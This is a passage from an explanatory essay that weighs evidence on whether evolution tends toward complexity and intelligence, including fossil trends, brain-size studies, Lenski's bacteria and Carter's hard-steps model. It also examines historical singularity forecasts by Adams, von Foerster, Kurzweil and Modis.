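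Fossils point to a third possibility, that complexity changes in a few distinct steps. *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity* (2019) finds that this pattern fits the backbones of mammals and their extinct forerunners better than a random walk or a steady rise. *Mammal backbones shine a light on the evolution of complexity*, an account of the same research, links the steps to the evolution of a more active life. If this is right, a varied backbone became useful when the animals' way of life changed, and no general tendency towards complexity was needed.

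### Crustacean limbs

The best evidence for a drive towards complexity comes from arthropods, the animals with jointed legs. In 1974 John Cisne counted the types of leg in free-living aquatic arthropods over about the past 540 million years. The average and maximum number of types rose for about half of that time and then levelled off. The minimum also rose for a while, which suggests a driven trend.

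Adamowicz, Purvis and Wills (2008), in *Increasing morphological complexity in multiple parallel lineages of the Crustacea*, studied complexity in crustaceans, the group that includes crabs, shrimps and woodlice. They measured it by how many kinds of limb an animal has and how much its limbs differ. Complexity rose across 66 groups, each roughly an order, in the fossil record. They then paired twelve extinct groups, all more than 250 million years old, with living relatives. The living group had more specialised limbs in ten or eleven of the twelve pairs, depending on which of five indices they used. If increases and decreases were equally likely, ten or more increases would occur only about 2% of the time.

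Trends can also arise because complex groups split more often or die out less. *Approaches to Macroevolution* (2017) points out that McShea's definition of a driven trend excludes this kind of sorting. Sorting cannot be the whole explanation for crustaceans, because most of the lines in the matched pairs changed in the same direction. It probably contributed, though, since the groups that died out tended to have more repetitive limbs than the average for their time.

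This is a driven trend, or very close to one, but it concerns a single feature. Across more than 500 crustacean features, evolution shows an overall bias towards loss and fusion, although many individual features lean the other way. The two findings are compatible because a crustacean that turns some legs into mouthparts and loses others ends up with fewer limbs of more kinds. Whether it has become more complex depends on what we count. Adamowicz did not claim a rule for all life. In remarks quoted in Science 2.0's *Increased complexity is this the first rule of evolution*, she cited bacteria as simple organisms that are among the most successful of all.

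*Early evolvability in arthropod tagmosis exemplified by a new radiodont* (2025) describes *Mosura*, a relative of arthropods that lived about 506 million years ago in what is now Canada. The rear of its body was a separate region of tightly packed segments with gills. According to the paper, bodies with more specialised regions became more common over time, but the origin and pace of this trend are poorly understood. If early relatives of arthropods already had such regions, the trend cannot have been a simple increase in complexity from an ancestor with a uniform body.

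Chipman's *An increase in animal diversity was facilitated by ecologically-driven brain complexity* proposes a cause that could have made several groups of animals more complex at once. During the Cambrian period, burrowers and predators made the sea a more complicated place to live. Chipman thinks this favoured animals with better senses and more elaborate nervous systems, and that evolution then reused the same genetic controls to build other specialised organs. This would have happened separately in arthropods, molluscs and segmented worms. The mechanism is plausible, but Chipman starts with groups that did become complex, out of about thirty major animal groups. Nematode worms lived through the same changes, stayed simple and may now have more species than any other group. Chipman leaves open why the groups differed, and sees no reason to think complexity is an advantage in itself.

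### The major transitions

Counting limbs may measure complexity on too small a scale. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry set out to explain "how and why this complexity has increased" (quoted in *Complexity, Natural Selection and the Evolution of Life and Humans*). They list eight transitions. Replicating molecules came together in compartments, and separate genes joined into chromosomes. DNA and proteins divided the work that RNA had done alone. Simple cells gave rise to cells with a nucleus (eukaryotes), and sexual reproduction evolved. Some single cells became animals, plants and fungi, some solitary animals formed colonies, and primate societies became human ones with language.

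After several of these transitions, things that had reproduced alone could reproduce only as part of a larger whole. Mitochondria, the parts of our cells that release energy from food, descend from free-living bacteria. They have transferred most of their remaining genes to the nucleus and can no longer live outside the cell. A change that is easy to make and hard to undo works like a ratchet, and would produce a driven trend even if selection seldom favoured the change.

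But the ratchet does not always hold. Baker's yeast descends from many-celled fungi, and some solitary bees descend from social ones. Even when the ratchet holds, it preserves a change that has already happened and does not cause the next one. Many-celled life has arisen at least twenty-five times by some counts, but the eukaryotic cell seems to have arisen only once in four billion years, which is poor evidence of a general drive towards complexity.

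McShea objects that the transitions have no single kind of complexity in common. Some add a level of parts within parts, but sex and language don't. He suspects that what the transitions share is closeness to human beings. His objection is a fair criticism of the list as a whole, but it doesn't apply to the transitions that do add a level, and he accepts that the number of levels rose before animals appeared. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry also claimed less than their readers sometimes suppose. They were explaining a handful of rare events, and in a paper of the same year they wrote that theory gives no reason to expect lineages in general to become more complex.

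### Parts that diverge by default

McShea later gave a reason to expect complexity to rise even without selection. In *Biology's First Law* (2010), he and the philosopher Robert Brandon proposed, as their zero-force evolutionary law, that the parts of an organism become more different from each other unless something prevents it, because each part varies on its own.

If the lengths of initially identical vertebrae change at random and independently, with variance σ² per generation, the expected variance among them after t generations is σ²t. With a typical change of a hundredth of a millimetre per generation, the spread reaches about one millimetre after 10,000 generations. Complexity here means differences between parts, whether or not they are useful. The law predicts that complexity will rise wherever a lineage starts, so it doesn't depend on a lower limit on complexity.

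Even weak selection can keep the vertebrae similar in length. If selection moves each vertebra towards the best length by a fraction k of the gap each generation, the variance stops growing at about σ²/(2k). If k is 0.001, the spread never gets much beyond 0.2 millimetres. Genes that affect the whole row also slow the divergence, since they change all the vertebrae together.

*Genome reduction as the dominant mode of evolution* (2013) traces the zero-force law to the second law of thermodynamics, but the calculation requires only independent variation. *Towards a Research Programme Aiming at Causes and Consequences of Reticulate Evolution* (2025) applies the law at every level from genes to groups of species. For example, a tissue becomes more complex as its cell types diverge.

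There is some direct evidence that complexity can increase without improvement. In 2013 Leonore Fleming and McShea examined laboratory fruit flies with visible mutations, which breeders keep alive even when they would not survive in the wild. The mutants' parts differed more from one another than those of normal flies. A molecular pump in fungi is an even clearer case. It contains a ring of six proteins that were once of two kinds. One gene was duplicated by accident, and each copy then lost the ability to fit in some of the positions. The ring now needs three kinds of protein to do the same job. In 2012 Joseph Thornton's group rebuilt the ancestral protein and showed that it could replace both of its descendants in living yeast.

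But the law can accommodate almost any result. Its proponents can attribute a rise in complexity to parts diverging by default, and the lack of a rise to selection or development stopping them, as McShea would now have to do for his mammal backbones. *Investigating the evolution and development of biological complexity* treats the law as a baseline for comparison and notes that its proposers accept that organisms are rarely, if ever, free of such constraints. A baseline is useful if biologists can measure the constraints separately, but it cannot show whether most lineages have become more or less complex. The calculation above also leaves out random changes that delete a part altogether.

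### Losing parts

Lineages very commonly lose structures as they evolve. "Much of evolution is downward in terms of morphological complexity," Gould says in *The Pattern of Life's History* (2001), and parasites were his favourite example. *Sacculina* is a barnacle that lives on crabs. The adult is a shapeless sac on the outside of the crab, with roots that spread through the crab's body and absorb food. It has no legs or gut because the crab moves and eats for it. Hundreds of thousands of species are parasites, and many of those that live deep inside their hosts have lost structures in a similar way. Gould was prepared to bet that lineages have a slight overall bias towards simplicity.

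He also saw a weakness in his own example, because someone who counted the stages of its life might call *Sacculina* more complex than an ordinary barnacle. Its larvae swim freely, and a female larva settles on a crab, develops a hollow dart and injects a few cells that grow into the adult.

Losses in genomes are easier to count. The bacterium that causes leprosy has about 1,600 working genes and more than 1,000 broken ones, while its relative that causes tuberculosis has about 4,000 working genes. *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside the cells of aphids, has around 600 genes, compared with more than 4,000 in its free-living relative *E. coli*. The leprosy bacterium and *Buchnera* both live inside hosts that supply much of what they need. In bacteria, mutations delete DNA more often than they add it, so a gene that selection no longer protects will usually disappear.

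*Genome reduction as the dominant mode of evolution* argues that genetic loss is the norm well beyond parasites. The common ancestor of living eukaryotes already had many introns, stretches of DNA that interrupt a gene and that the cell cuts out of the gene's working copy. Most lineages have since lost introns, and baker's yeast has about 300 left in some 6,000 genes. The ancestor of the archaea, a group of single-celled organisms, also seems to have had more genes than many of its descendants. In this account, genomes become more complex in short bursts of innovation, followed by much longer periods of loss. Reconstructing these genomes involves a good deal of guesswork, but the pattern fits the fossil evidence that complexity rose in steps better than it fits a steady push towards complexity.

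Not every genome has shrunk. *Driven progressive evolution of genome sequence complexity in Cyanobacteria* (2020) applies McShea's tests to a group of photosynthetic bacteria and finds a driven increase, which is striking because bacteria are so close to Gould's wall. But it measures patterns in the DNA sequence, which may have little to do with how many parts the cell has.

*Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space* (2026) combines a general bias towards simplicity with a rising maximum complexity, as the 45:55 random walk does. It finds no consensus on what causes the rise, and suggests that default divergence, useless parts that become indispensable, and selection may operate at different scales. Present evidence does not show that life as a whole is driven towards complexity, although some groups have been driven towards it in some of their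 parts.

### What a drive would give Teilhard and Kurzweil

If future work showed that most lineages tend to become more complex, Teilhard's view would rest on more than a list of favourable cases, and there would be some reason to expect complex life on other planets that have life. But this would not show that radial energy exists, because ordinary selection or random divergence could explain the tendency.

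Even a widespread trend towards complexity would not establish Teilhard's Omega, a common destination for evolution. In 2012 William Ratcliff and colleagues grew single-celled yeast in tubes and repeatedly kept the cells that sank fastest. Within sixty days the yeast was growing in many-celled clusters, which sink faster than single cells. This was a small step towards complexity, and selection for fast sinking fully explains it. If the team had kept the cells that floated longest, they would have had no reason to expect clusters. Similarly, crustacean legs evolved into mouthparts because the change helped the animals feed at the time, and the ancestors of the parasitic barnacle *Sacculina* lost their legs because they no longer needed them. Selection for local advantage can carry many lineages in the same direction while their circumstances are similar, but it gives them no common destination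 and no protection if circumstances change.

Kurzweil's argument could do without the destination that Teilhard's requires, but it does depend on acceleration. A constant bias towards complexity doesn't produce acceleration. If lineages move up with probability p, their average complexity eventually rises linearly, by 2p − 1 per step. If parts diverge by default, the spread between them grows with the square root of time, so growth slows down. Growth becomes exponential only if lineages gain complexity in proportion to what they already have. Li and colleagues found a hint of this in mammal backbones, where columns that were already complex tended to gain more complexity. But the correlation was weak, and a column's evenness can never exceed 1. In the arthropods Cisne studied, the number of leg types stopped rising long before the present.

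## Were large brains and technology bound to evolve?

Teilhard's and Kurzweil's arguments both depend on evolution tending to produce minds. A tendency to evolve more kinds of limb would not support them on its own. Teilhard called the growth of nervous systems evolution's main axis, and Kurzweil's fourth epoch cannot begin until some animal has a brain that can plan and hands that can build. If intelligence is a side branch that evolved by chance on one planet, both men were wrong to see it as evolution's direction.

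### Brain size in mammals

A sperm whale's brain weighs about eight kilograms, six times as much as a human's, mostly because the whale is enormous. Biologists therefore compare an animal's brain mass with the mass expected for its body size. The usual formula is y = ax^b, where y is brain mass and x is body mass. On logarithmic scales this is a straight line, log y = log a + b log x, and species above the line have large brains for their size. The psychologist Harry Jerison used a = 0.12 and b = 2/3 for mammals, with masses in grams. A 65-kilogram mammal should then have a brain of about 194 grams. The human brain weighs about 1,350 grams, seven times the predicted mass, while the sperm whale's brain is little more than half the mass the formula predicts.

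The whale's low score is partly an artifact of the formula. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, studied 1,504 species and found that the relationship between brain and body mass is curved even on logarithmic scales. Brain size changes about 44% less with body mass in the largest mammals than in the smallest, so a formula that assumes a straight line underestimates the relative brain size of large animals. *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon* reports the same curve in birds.

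Jerison thought that relative brain size had generally risen over time. Shultz and Dunbar (2010), in *Encephalization is not a universal macroevolutionary phenomenon in mammals*, reply that his data mainly show brain sizes spreading out, which a passive trend would also produce. They tested whether later species had larger brains after allowing for body size, using 511 living and extinct species. Brains had grown in primates, in whales and dolphins, in carnivores, and in the group that includes horses and rhinos. They had not grown in insectivores such as shrews, or in the even-toed hoofed mammals as a whole. Within the carnivores, brains grew in dogs and their relatives but not in cats and theirs. The result for insectivores is weak because only four of the 33 species were fossils.

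Once Venditti and colleagues allowed for the bend, they found a trend in only three orders: primates, carnivores and rodents. Shultz and Dunbar had not tested rodents. The two studies' results differ for whales and horses, but both show growth in primates and carnivores and none in many other mammals. The primate trend is the strongest. Brain mass increased along more than 80% of the branches of the primate family tree, while body mass increased along fewer than 65%. On the branch leading to humans, relative brain size evolved 23 times as fast as the background rate for mammals.

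Primates have had a driven trend towards larger brains for more than 55 million years, but mammals in general have not. This makes sense because brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so selection will enlarge it only where the benefits outweigh the energy it uses. Shultz and Dunbar found that brains grew fastest in groups where more species live in stable societies, though they had only six large groups to compare. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* reaches a different conclusion about octopuses, squid and their relatives. Large brains seem to have been useful for different reasons in different animals, as one would expect from selection for local advantage.

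### Convergence against the replayed tape

The British palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris has made the most thorough case that something like us was bound to evolve. He relies on convergence, the independent evolution of similar features in separate lineages. If only a few designs work well, selection should produce them repeatedly. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that image-forming eyes evolved some forty times. Conway Morris's 2010 paper *Evolution* extends the argument to microbes. Bacteria and archaea independently evolved a rotating motor for swimming, and both include species that thrive in brine or extreme heat.

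Intelligence has also evolved more than once. Crows, octopuses and chimpanzees all use tools. The last common ancestor of octopuses and mammals was probably a tiny worm without much of a brain, so the two lines evolved large brains separately.

This is good evidence that clever animals are fairly likely to evolve once animals have nerves, but weaker evidence about technology. Dolphins have had large brains for millions of years without hands or fire. A list of convergences also omits the lineages that had the same opportunity but evolved differently. New Zealand separated from other land about 80 million years ago, and its birds took over many of the roles that mammals play elsewhere. One of them, the kea, is a remarkably clever parrot, but no species there made fire before people arrived about seven centuries ago.

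Gould drew the opposite conclusion from the history of life in *Wonderful Life* (1989). He imagined rewinding the tape of life to a distant point and letting it run again. Even after a million replays, he doubted that "anything like *Homo sapiens* would ever evolve again." Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, follows the philosopher John Beatty in separating two ideas that Gould conflated: that identical starting points can lead to different outcomes, and that a small early change can alter everything after it.

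Gould and Conway Morris also differ over how similar an outcome has to be to count as a repeat. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, give the example of the woodpecker and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar. Both find grubs in dead wood and dig them out, but the bird uses its beak and the lemur uses its teeth and a long, thin finger. The same way of life evolved twice with different anatomy. Teilhard and Kurzweil need only this looser kind of repetition, since a technological mind need not have human anatomy. Gould could be right that *Homo sapiens* was not bound to evolve and still be wrong about whether some technological mind was.

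### Twelve flasks of bacteria

Gould thought nobody could perform his experiment, but the American biologist Richard Lenski had already started a small version of it. In 1988 he founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single clone. Every day his laboratory moves one hundredth of each population into fresh liquid, where it grows back to its former size. A hundredfold increase takes between six and seven doublings, so the bacteria go through more than 2,000 generations a year. Every 500 generations the laboratory freezes samples, which it can revive.

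The twelve populations had passed 65,000 generations by 2018, and most of their evolution was repeatable. All of them evolved faster growth and larger cells. Helpful mutations often occurred in the same genes, though rarely at the same position within them.

The biggest exception involved citrate. The liquid contains a little glucose, which the bacteria eat, and citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot eat when oxygen is present. Only one of the twelve populations has evolved the ability to do so. This happened after about 31,000 generations, and the population soon grew several times larger.

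That population may have had one extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any of the twelve at any time, or earlier mutations may have prepared the way. To find out, Blount and his colleagues revived bacteria from sixteen points in the population's history and replayed their evolution thousands of times. Citrate use evolved again only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later. Blount found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among nine trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. The decisive mutation copied a stretch of DNA in a way that put a silent gene for importing citrate under the control of a switch that works when oxygen is present. Earlier mutations, which had spread for other reasons, made that step more likely or more useful.

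Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, question what this implies about contingency. Their laboratory had earlier produced citrate users in as few as twelve generations by selecting directly for them. Blount and colleagues answer that such mutants appear only under prolonged, intense selection. Both results can be true, because an ability that rarely evolves under some conditions can evolve routinely under others. Whether a trait was bound to evolve therefore depends on the conditions, and nobody knows which conditions select for technology.

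Blount and colleagues also conclude that evolution repeats itself more often in close relatives, which share genes and ways of developing, than in distant ones. So a trend shared by many primates is weak evidence of what would happen in life that began separately.

### Why our own existence proves little

The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth does not show that it was likely to evolve. Suppose there are two universes, each with a trillion Earth-like planets. Intelligent life evolves on half the planets in one universe and on only ten in the other. In both universes, everyone who asks how likely intelligence was to evolve lives on a planet where it did. You therefore cannot infer which universe you are in from the fact that intelligence evolved on your planet. That fact is evidence only against theories on which intelligence would probably never evolve anywhere. Some philosophers think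 your existence does favour the universe with more observers, but this is disputed.

The same observer selection effect applies to our ancestors. Anyone who traces human ancestry will find that brains grew larger over time, because otherwise nobody would be able to trace it. Crows and octopuses are better evidence on whether large brains were bound to evolve, since we could have existed without them.

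### Carter's hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that the date of our arrival gives some evidence of how likely intelligence was to evolve. The Sun will burn steadily for about ten billion years, and humans appeared near the middle of that time. Carter saw no reason why the pace of evolution should match the life of a star. If intelligence usually took far less than ten billion years, we should find ourselves on a younger Earth, and if it usually took about that long, the match would be a coincidence. If it usually takes far longer, most planets never produce it, and the few that do tend to produce it well into the time available. Carter chose this last explanation and proposed that our evolution had required one or two "hard" steps, each unlikely to happen before the Sun burned out.

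In his model, a planet stays habitable for a time T, and intelligence requires n hard steps in a fixed order. Each step, once it becomes possible, has the same very small chance of happening in any million years. On the rare planets where all n steps happen, every ordered set of dates is about equally likely, as if someone had thrown n darts at random along a line of length T. On average the darts divide the line into n + 1 equal gaps, so step m is expected at mT/(n + 1) and the last step at nT/(n + 1).

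If T is ten billion years, the expected time of a single step is five billion, close to the Earth's age of 4.5 billion. But the Sun is slowly brightening and will probably make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, takes T to be about 5.7 billion years and places humans at 0.8 of T, or 4.6 billion.

| Hard steps | Expected date of the last step, in billions of years | Fit to the actual date, compared with one step |
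|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 1.3 |

The last column shows how probable the actual date is for each number of steps, which is proportional to n × 0.8^(n−1). Four and five steps tie for the best fit, but the date is only twice as probable with them as with one step, so a single date is weak evidence of the number of steps. It is even weaker evidence of how rare intelligence is. If each of four steps takes ten habitable lifetimes on average, about one planet in 260,000 completes them all. If each takes a hundred lifetimes, about one in 2.4 billion does, yet the expected dates on the successful planets are practically the same.

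Carter first suggested the genetic code and the last great advance in the brain as hard steps, and in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) he considered a longer list. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) proposes a similar pair, the genetic code and symbolic language. The most popular candidates are the origin of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, the eukaryotic cell, animals and humans. Each seems to have arisen only once, and they are spaced fairly evenly, about 840 million years apart on average, as the model predicts. Teilhard also believed that life and thought had each arisen only once, but he inferred that the universe would not let them fail, whereas in Carter's model a single origin is a sign of luck.

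### A slow planet

Carter found it hard to think of anything that would delay intelligence if its evolution were easy. Mills and colleagues reply that one cause is obvious to geologists, because the Earth had too little oxygen for most of its history. From the highest places where people live permanently, they estimate that humans need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level. Fires in the open need about 88%. Oxygen settled near its present level only about 400 million years ago, when 91% of the Earth's history had passed. Eukaryotic cells and animals need much less oxygen, but there was probably too little even for them during the first half of that history. We would therefore have arrived late even if every step had been easy once there was enough oxygen.

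Mills and colleagues also doubt that a step must have been unlikely because it seems to have happened only once. Other lineages may have taken it and died out. The first to succeed may have occupied the available space, or changed the world so that no others could repeat the step. Plants and algae, for example, get their photosynthetic machinery from a bacterium that an ancestral cell captured more than a billion years ago. Biologists long treated this as a unique event, until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had captured another such bacterium roughly 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had died out long ago, we would probably never have known about the second capture.

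Mills and colleagues show that we can explain our late arrival without the hard-steps model. They do not claim to have refuted the model, and their explanation does not show that the steps were easy. It also requires the rise of oxygen to have been likely. They argue that this rise may have been only a matter of time once photosynthesis had evolved, but the origin of photosynthesis is one of the disputed steps.

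Watson defends the model but accepts that the planet caused long delays, and he adds them to the calculation. If the next step is impossible for a total of D years after earlier ones, the expected date of the last of n steps becomes (nT + D)/(n + 1). With a delay of 1.5 billion years, two steps give 4.3 billion years and three give 4.65 billion. The number of steps whose expected date is closest to the actual one falls from four to two or three, including the evolution of humans. Watson thinks the earlier steps were photosynthesis and probably the eukaryotic cell.

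He counts humans as an unlikely step because he sees no basic reason why a technological species could not have evolved at any time in the past 500 million years. The oxygen estimates shorten this to about 400 million, but that is still a long time for land animals to go without developing technology. Competition from the first technological species cannot explain the delay, because it could only have excluded species that came later. Mills and colleagues suggest that an earlier industrial civilisation might have left no clear trace, though nobody has found evidence of one. But the delay does not prove that the step was hard. If the air stays breathable for another billion years, a step that takes 500 million years on average would very probably happen in time, and a wait of 400 million years would not be unusual.

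Telescope observations may settle part of the dispute. Mills and colleagues expect oxygen-rich air to be common on old, Earth-like planets, while Watson predicts that we will almost certainly not find any planet where photosynthesis has produced it. Because some lifeless reactions also release oxygen, astronomers would need to find it together with a gas such as methane, which oxygen would destroy if nothing replenished it. Finding both would be strong evidence that photosynthesis is not a hard step. It would not show whether animals usually go on to develop technology, which we could learn only by finding signs of technology elsewhere.

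## Do the dates of past milestones point to a singularity?

The popular candidates for hard steps in evolution are spaced fairly evenly through the Earth's history. But in lists of great events that continue to writing, the steam engine and the computer, the gaps between entries shrink from billions of years to decades. If the gaps keep shrinking by the same proportion, infinitely many great events will fit into a finite time. Writers who have tried to calculate when such a process would end, from milestones or from population growth, have arrived at 1921, 2004, 2026, 2027, 2029 and 2040.

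### Growth with an end date

Exponential growth has a fixed doubling time and never reaches infinity. *News just in* (Hart, 2026) gives the example of well-fed bacteria that double every few hours.

In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks as the quantity grows. The simplest case is a population whose growth rate per head is proportional to its size:

dN/dt = N²/C, with the solution N = C/(t_s − t).

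N becomes infinite at the date t_s, and each doubling takes half of the time left before then. Suppose a town has 1,000 people and its singularity is 100 years away. It has 2,000 people after 50 years, 4,000 after 75 and 8,000 after 87½, and it passes a billion less than an hour before the singularity. If the town had instead doubled every 50 years, it would have 4,000 people after 100 years.

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, recommends a simple test from physics, plotting 1/N instead of the population N. If growth is hyperbolic, the points fall along a straight line that reaches zero at t_s, the date when N would become infinite. No real population can become infinite, so a good fit means that the growth must change before that date, but it doesn't show how.

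### Henry Adams and the square root of time

Henry Adams announced his law of acceleration in 1904 and made it more definite in a 1909 essay, reprinted in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919). He borrowed the idea of a phase from chemistry, where ice, water and steam are phases of one substance. He proposed that human thought had spent many thousands of years in a religious phase and entered a mechanical one around 1600, with Galileo, Bacon and Descartes. An electric phase would follow, and then an "ethereal" one in which people thought in pure mathematics. He assumed that the speed of thought in each phase was the square of its speed in the previous one, and that each phase lasted the square root of the previous one's length in years.

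| Phase | Adams's main version | With a longer mechanical phase |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | 300 years, to 1900 | 400 years, to 2000 |
| Electric | about 17½ years, to 1917 | 20 years, to 2020 |
| Ethereal | about 4 years, to 1921 | about 4½ years, to about 2025 |

Adams thought the extra century made a negligible difference to the last phase. He was right about the phase's length, which grows by a few months, but the extra century also moves the end of the series by more than a hundred years.

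A worse problem is that the square root of a length of time depends on the unit, and nothing about the history of thought makes the year the right one. If Adams had counted in months, the 300 years would have been 3,600 months, whose square root is 60, so the electric phase would have lasted five years and ended in 1905. If he had counted in centuries, it would have lasted 173 years and ended in 2073.

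The phases do not shrink to nothing either, because repeated square roots approach one. After the ethereal phase there could be a phase of two years, then one of about seventeen months, and so on for ever, each lasting more than a year. Adams stopped at the ethereal phase because he thought it would bring thought to the limit of its possibilities. He was unsure what would follow, perhaps a long stationary period or human control of cosmic forces. He also left it to physicists to find the right values, and told them to try another arrangement if one did not fit the facts, which makes his theory very hard to refute.

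### Doomsday, 13 November 2026

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a much better-supported formula in the journal *Science*. They accepted that crowding slows the growth of most populations, because the members compete. But people can communicate, and so they can work as one coalition against nature. The more people there are, the better their technology, and the faster they multiply. Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, and obtained

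N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

The typical error was 7%. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used the population figures of his day to predict the same end date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

The figure 2026.87 corresponds to Friday, 13 November 2026. The paper's title includes that date, a choice that *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* calls a public-relations masterpiece. 13 November was also von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, since the paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way.

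| Year | Formula, in billions | Actual population, in billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

For more than thirty years the formula predicted world population very well, and if anything its figures were too low. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby reported in *Science* that the population was "Still Ahead of Schedule". According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, it was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the date. Soon afterwards the real population fell below the formula's prediction.

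The growth rate had fallen behind the formula much earlier. The formula requires growth of 0.99/(2026.87 − t) a year, which is 1.5% in 1960, 1.9% in 1975 and 2.7% in 1990. Actual growth was about 2% in the 1960s, when it peaked (Shendruk, 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*), and it fell below the required rate in the mid-1970s. By then, the fast growth of the 1960s had put the total population so far ahead of the formula that the formula took another twenty years to catch up. During those years, someone who checked only the total would not have seen that growth was already too slow for the forecast to hold.

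The mechanism failed because people chose to have fewer children. Shendruk puts today's global birth rate at roughly half that of 1960. Better technology did keep more people alive, as von Foerster expected, but parents had smaller families as countries grew richer and fewer children died. Cohen says that von Foerster did not allow for this. That is a fair criticism of the equation but not of the paper, which ended by proposing that societies cut the average family to a little over two children. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, Rocha (2026) argues that the doomsday prediction was tongue-in-cheek and that von Foerster expected such a control to limit the population.

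Using better data, Yakovenko finds that a single hyperbola does not fit two thousand years of population growth. Until about 1700, population followed a slower curve, whose singularity lies in the year 3130. Growth then became about four times as fast, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, and the new curve has its singularity in 2030. A demographer in 1700 with perfect figures could therefore have predicted a date eleven centuries later than 2030, which undermines the story about Charlemagne. After 2000, the data depart from the new curve too.

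Yakovenko replaces the singularity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. This date comes mostly from the formula he uses to remove the infinity, which is symmetrical and so puts the peak exactly when the singularity would have occurred. The United Nations, which projects births and deaths by age, expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

In von Foerster's loop, more people produced more technology, which led to more people, but that last step stopped holding. The loop could resume if machines did the inventing, because a rich society can buy more machines without anyone having more children. That is a reason to take Good's intelligence explosion seriously, but it depends on how machines and research work, and the old population curve is not further evidence for it.

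### Kurzweil's countdown

Kurzweil's graph "Countdown to Singularity" plots events instead of people. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step is a factor of ten. The gap from the first life to complex cells is two billion years, and the gap from the personal computer to the World Wide Web is fourteen years. Nearly all the events in between lie close to a straight line.

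The gap shrinks about tenfold each time the event's age does, so it is always about the same share of that age. The rate of events therefore grows hyperbolically, not exponentially. Kurzweil's law requires the rate of progress to double every decade, but on this graph it doubles whenever the age halves. A billion years ago a doubling took half a billion years, and the graph gives a doubling time of ten years only for events about twenty years old. The graph therefore conflicts with the law it is supposed to illustrate. If the line is extended, the rate becomes infinite at an age of zero, which is when Kurzweil drew the graph, not in 2045.

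His choice of biological events produces some of the crowding. Between the Cambrian period and the invention of art, the graph marks the arrival of mammals, primates, the superfamily of apes, the family Hominidae, the genus *Homo*, *Homo sapiens* and modern humans. Each of these groups belongs to the one before, and smaller groups generally begin later than the larger groups that contain them. A list of the ever smaller groups that contain a species of beetle would also have later and later dates.

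Kurzweil answers that the line does not depend on his choice of milestones. He plots fifteen lists of key events together, and they scatter around the same line. The lists include ones from the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. Two come from Theodore Modis, the physicist and forecaster who predicts that complexity will soon decline.

### Modis reads the same list the other way

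Modis merged thirteen sources into 28 "canonical" milestones, each a cluster of events with an average date. The first is the Big Bang and the last, dated 1995, is the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome. Averaging makes some dates inaccurate, placing the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs about eleven million years too late and the start of agriculture some seven thousand years too early.

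He assumes that a milestone's importance is the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and that all 28 are equally important. The complexity each one adds is then proportional to 1/ΔT, where ΔT is the gap that follows it. A milestone followed by a gap of 50 years scores 0.02, and one followed by a gap of 5,000 years scores 0.0002. The score measures only how quickly milestones follow one another, so the transistor and a world war would score the same if the gaps after them were equal.

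Modis fitted two curves to these scores, with the number of the milestone, not the date, on the horizontal axis. One was exponential. The other was an S-curve for the total, so that the complexity added by each milestone rises and falls like a bell. The two fit about equally well except at the latest point, which the exponential overestimates. They lead to completely different futures:

| Milestone | Exponential | S-curve |
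|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30 | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31 | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32 | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33 | 2021 | 2515 |

In the exponential column, each gap is a little less than half the one before. A curve that is exponential in the number of milestones is hyperbolic in years. The gaps add up to a finite time, so infinitely many later milestones would have arrived by about 2022. This extrapolation has clearly failed, although Kurzweil did not use it to get his date of 2045.

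It doesn't follow that the S-curve is right. The last five gaps on Modis's list are 901, 316, 123, 50 and 45 years. Each gap is less than half the one before, except the last, which is only slightly shorter. The evidence for a slowdown in these dates depends on that last gap, which runs from a cluster around 1950, with the transistor, DNA and nuclear energy, to the Internet cluster of 1995. Kurzweil's graph includes the personal computer between them. If Modis had made it a separate milestone in 1977, the 45 years would have become 27 and 18, and most of the slowdown would have disappeared. His other evidence was the simulated cup of coffee and cream, whose rise and fall in complexity was probably an illusion.

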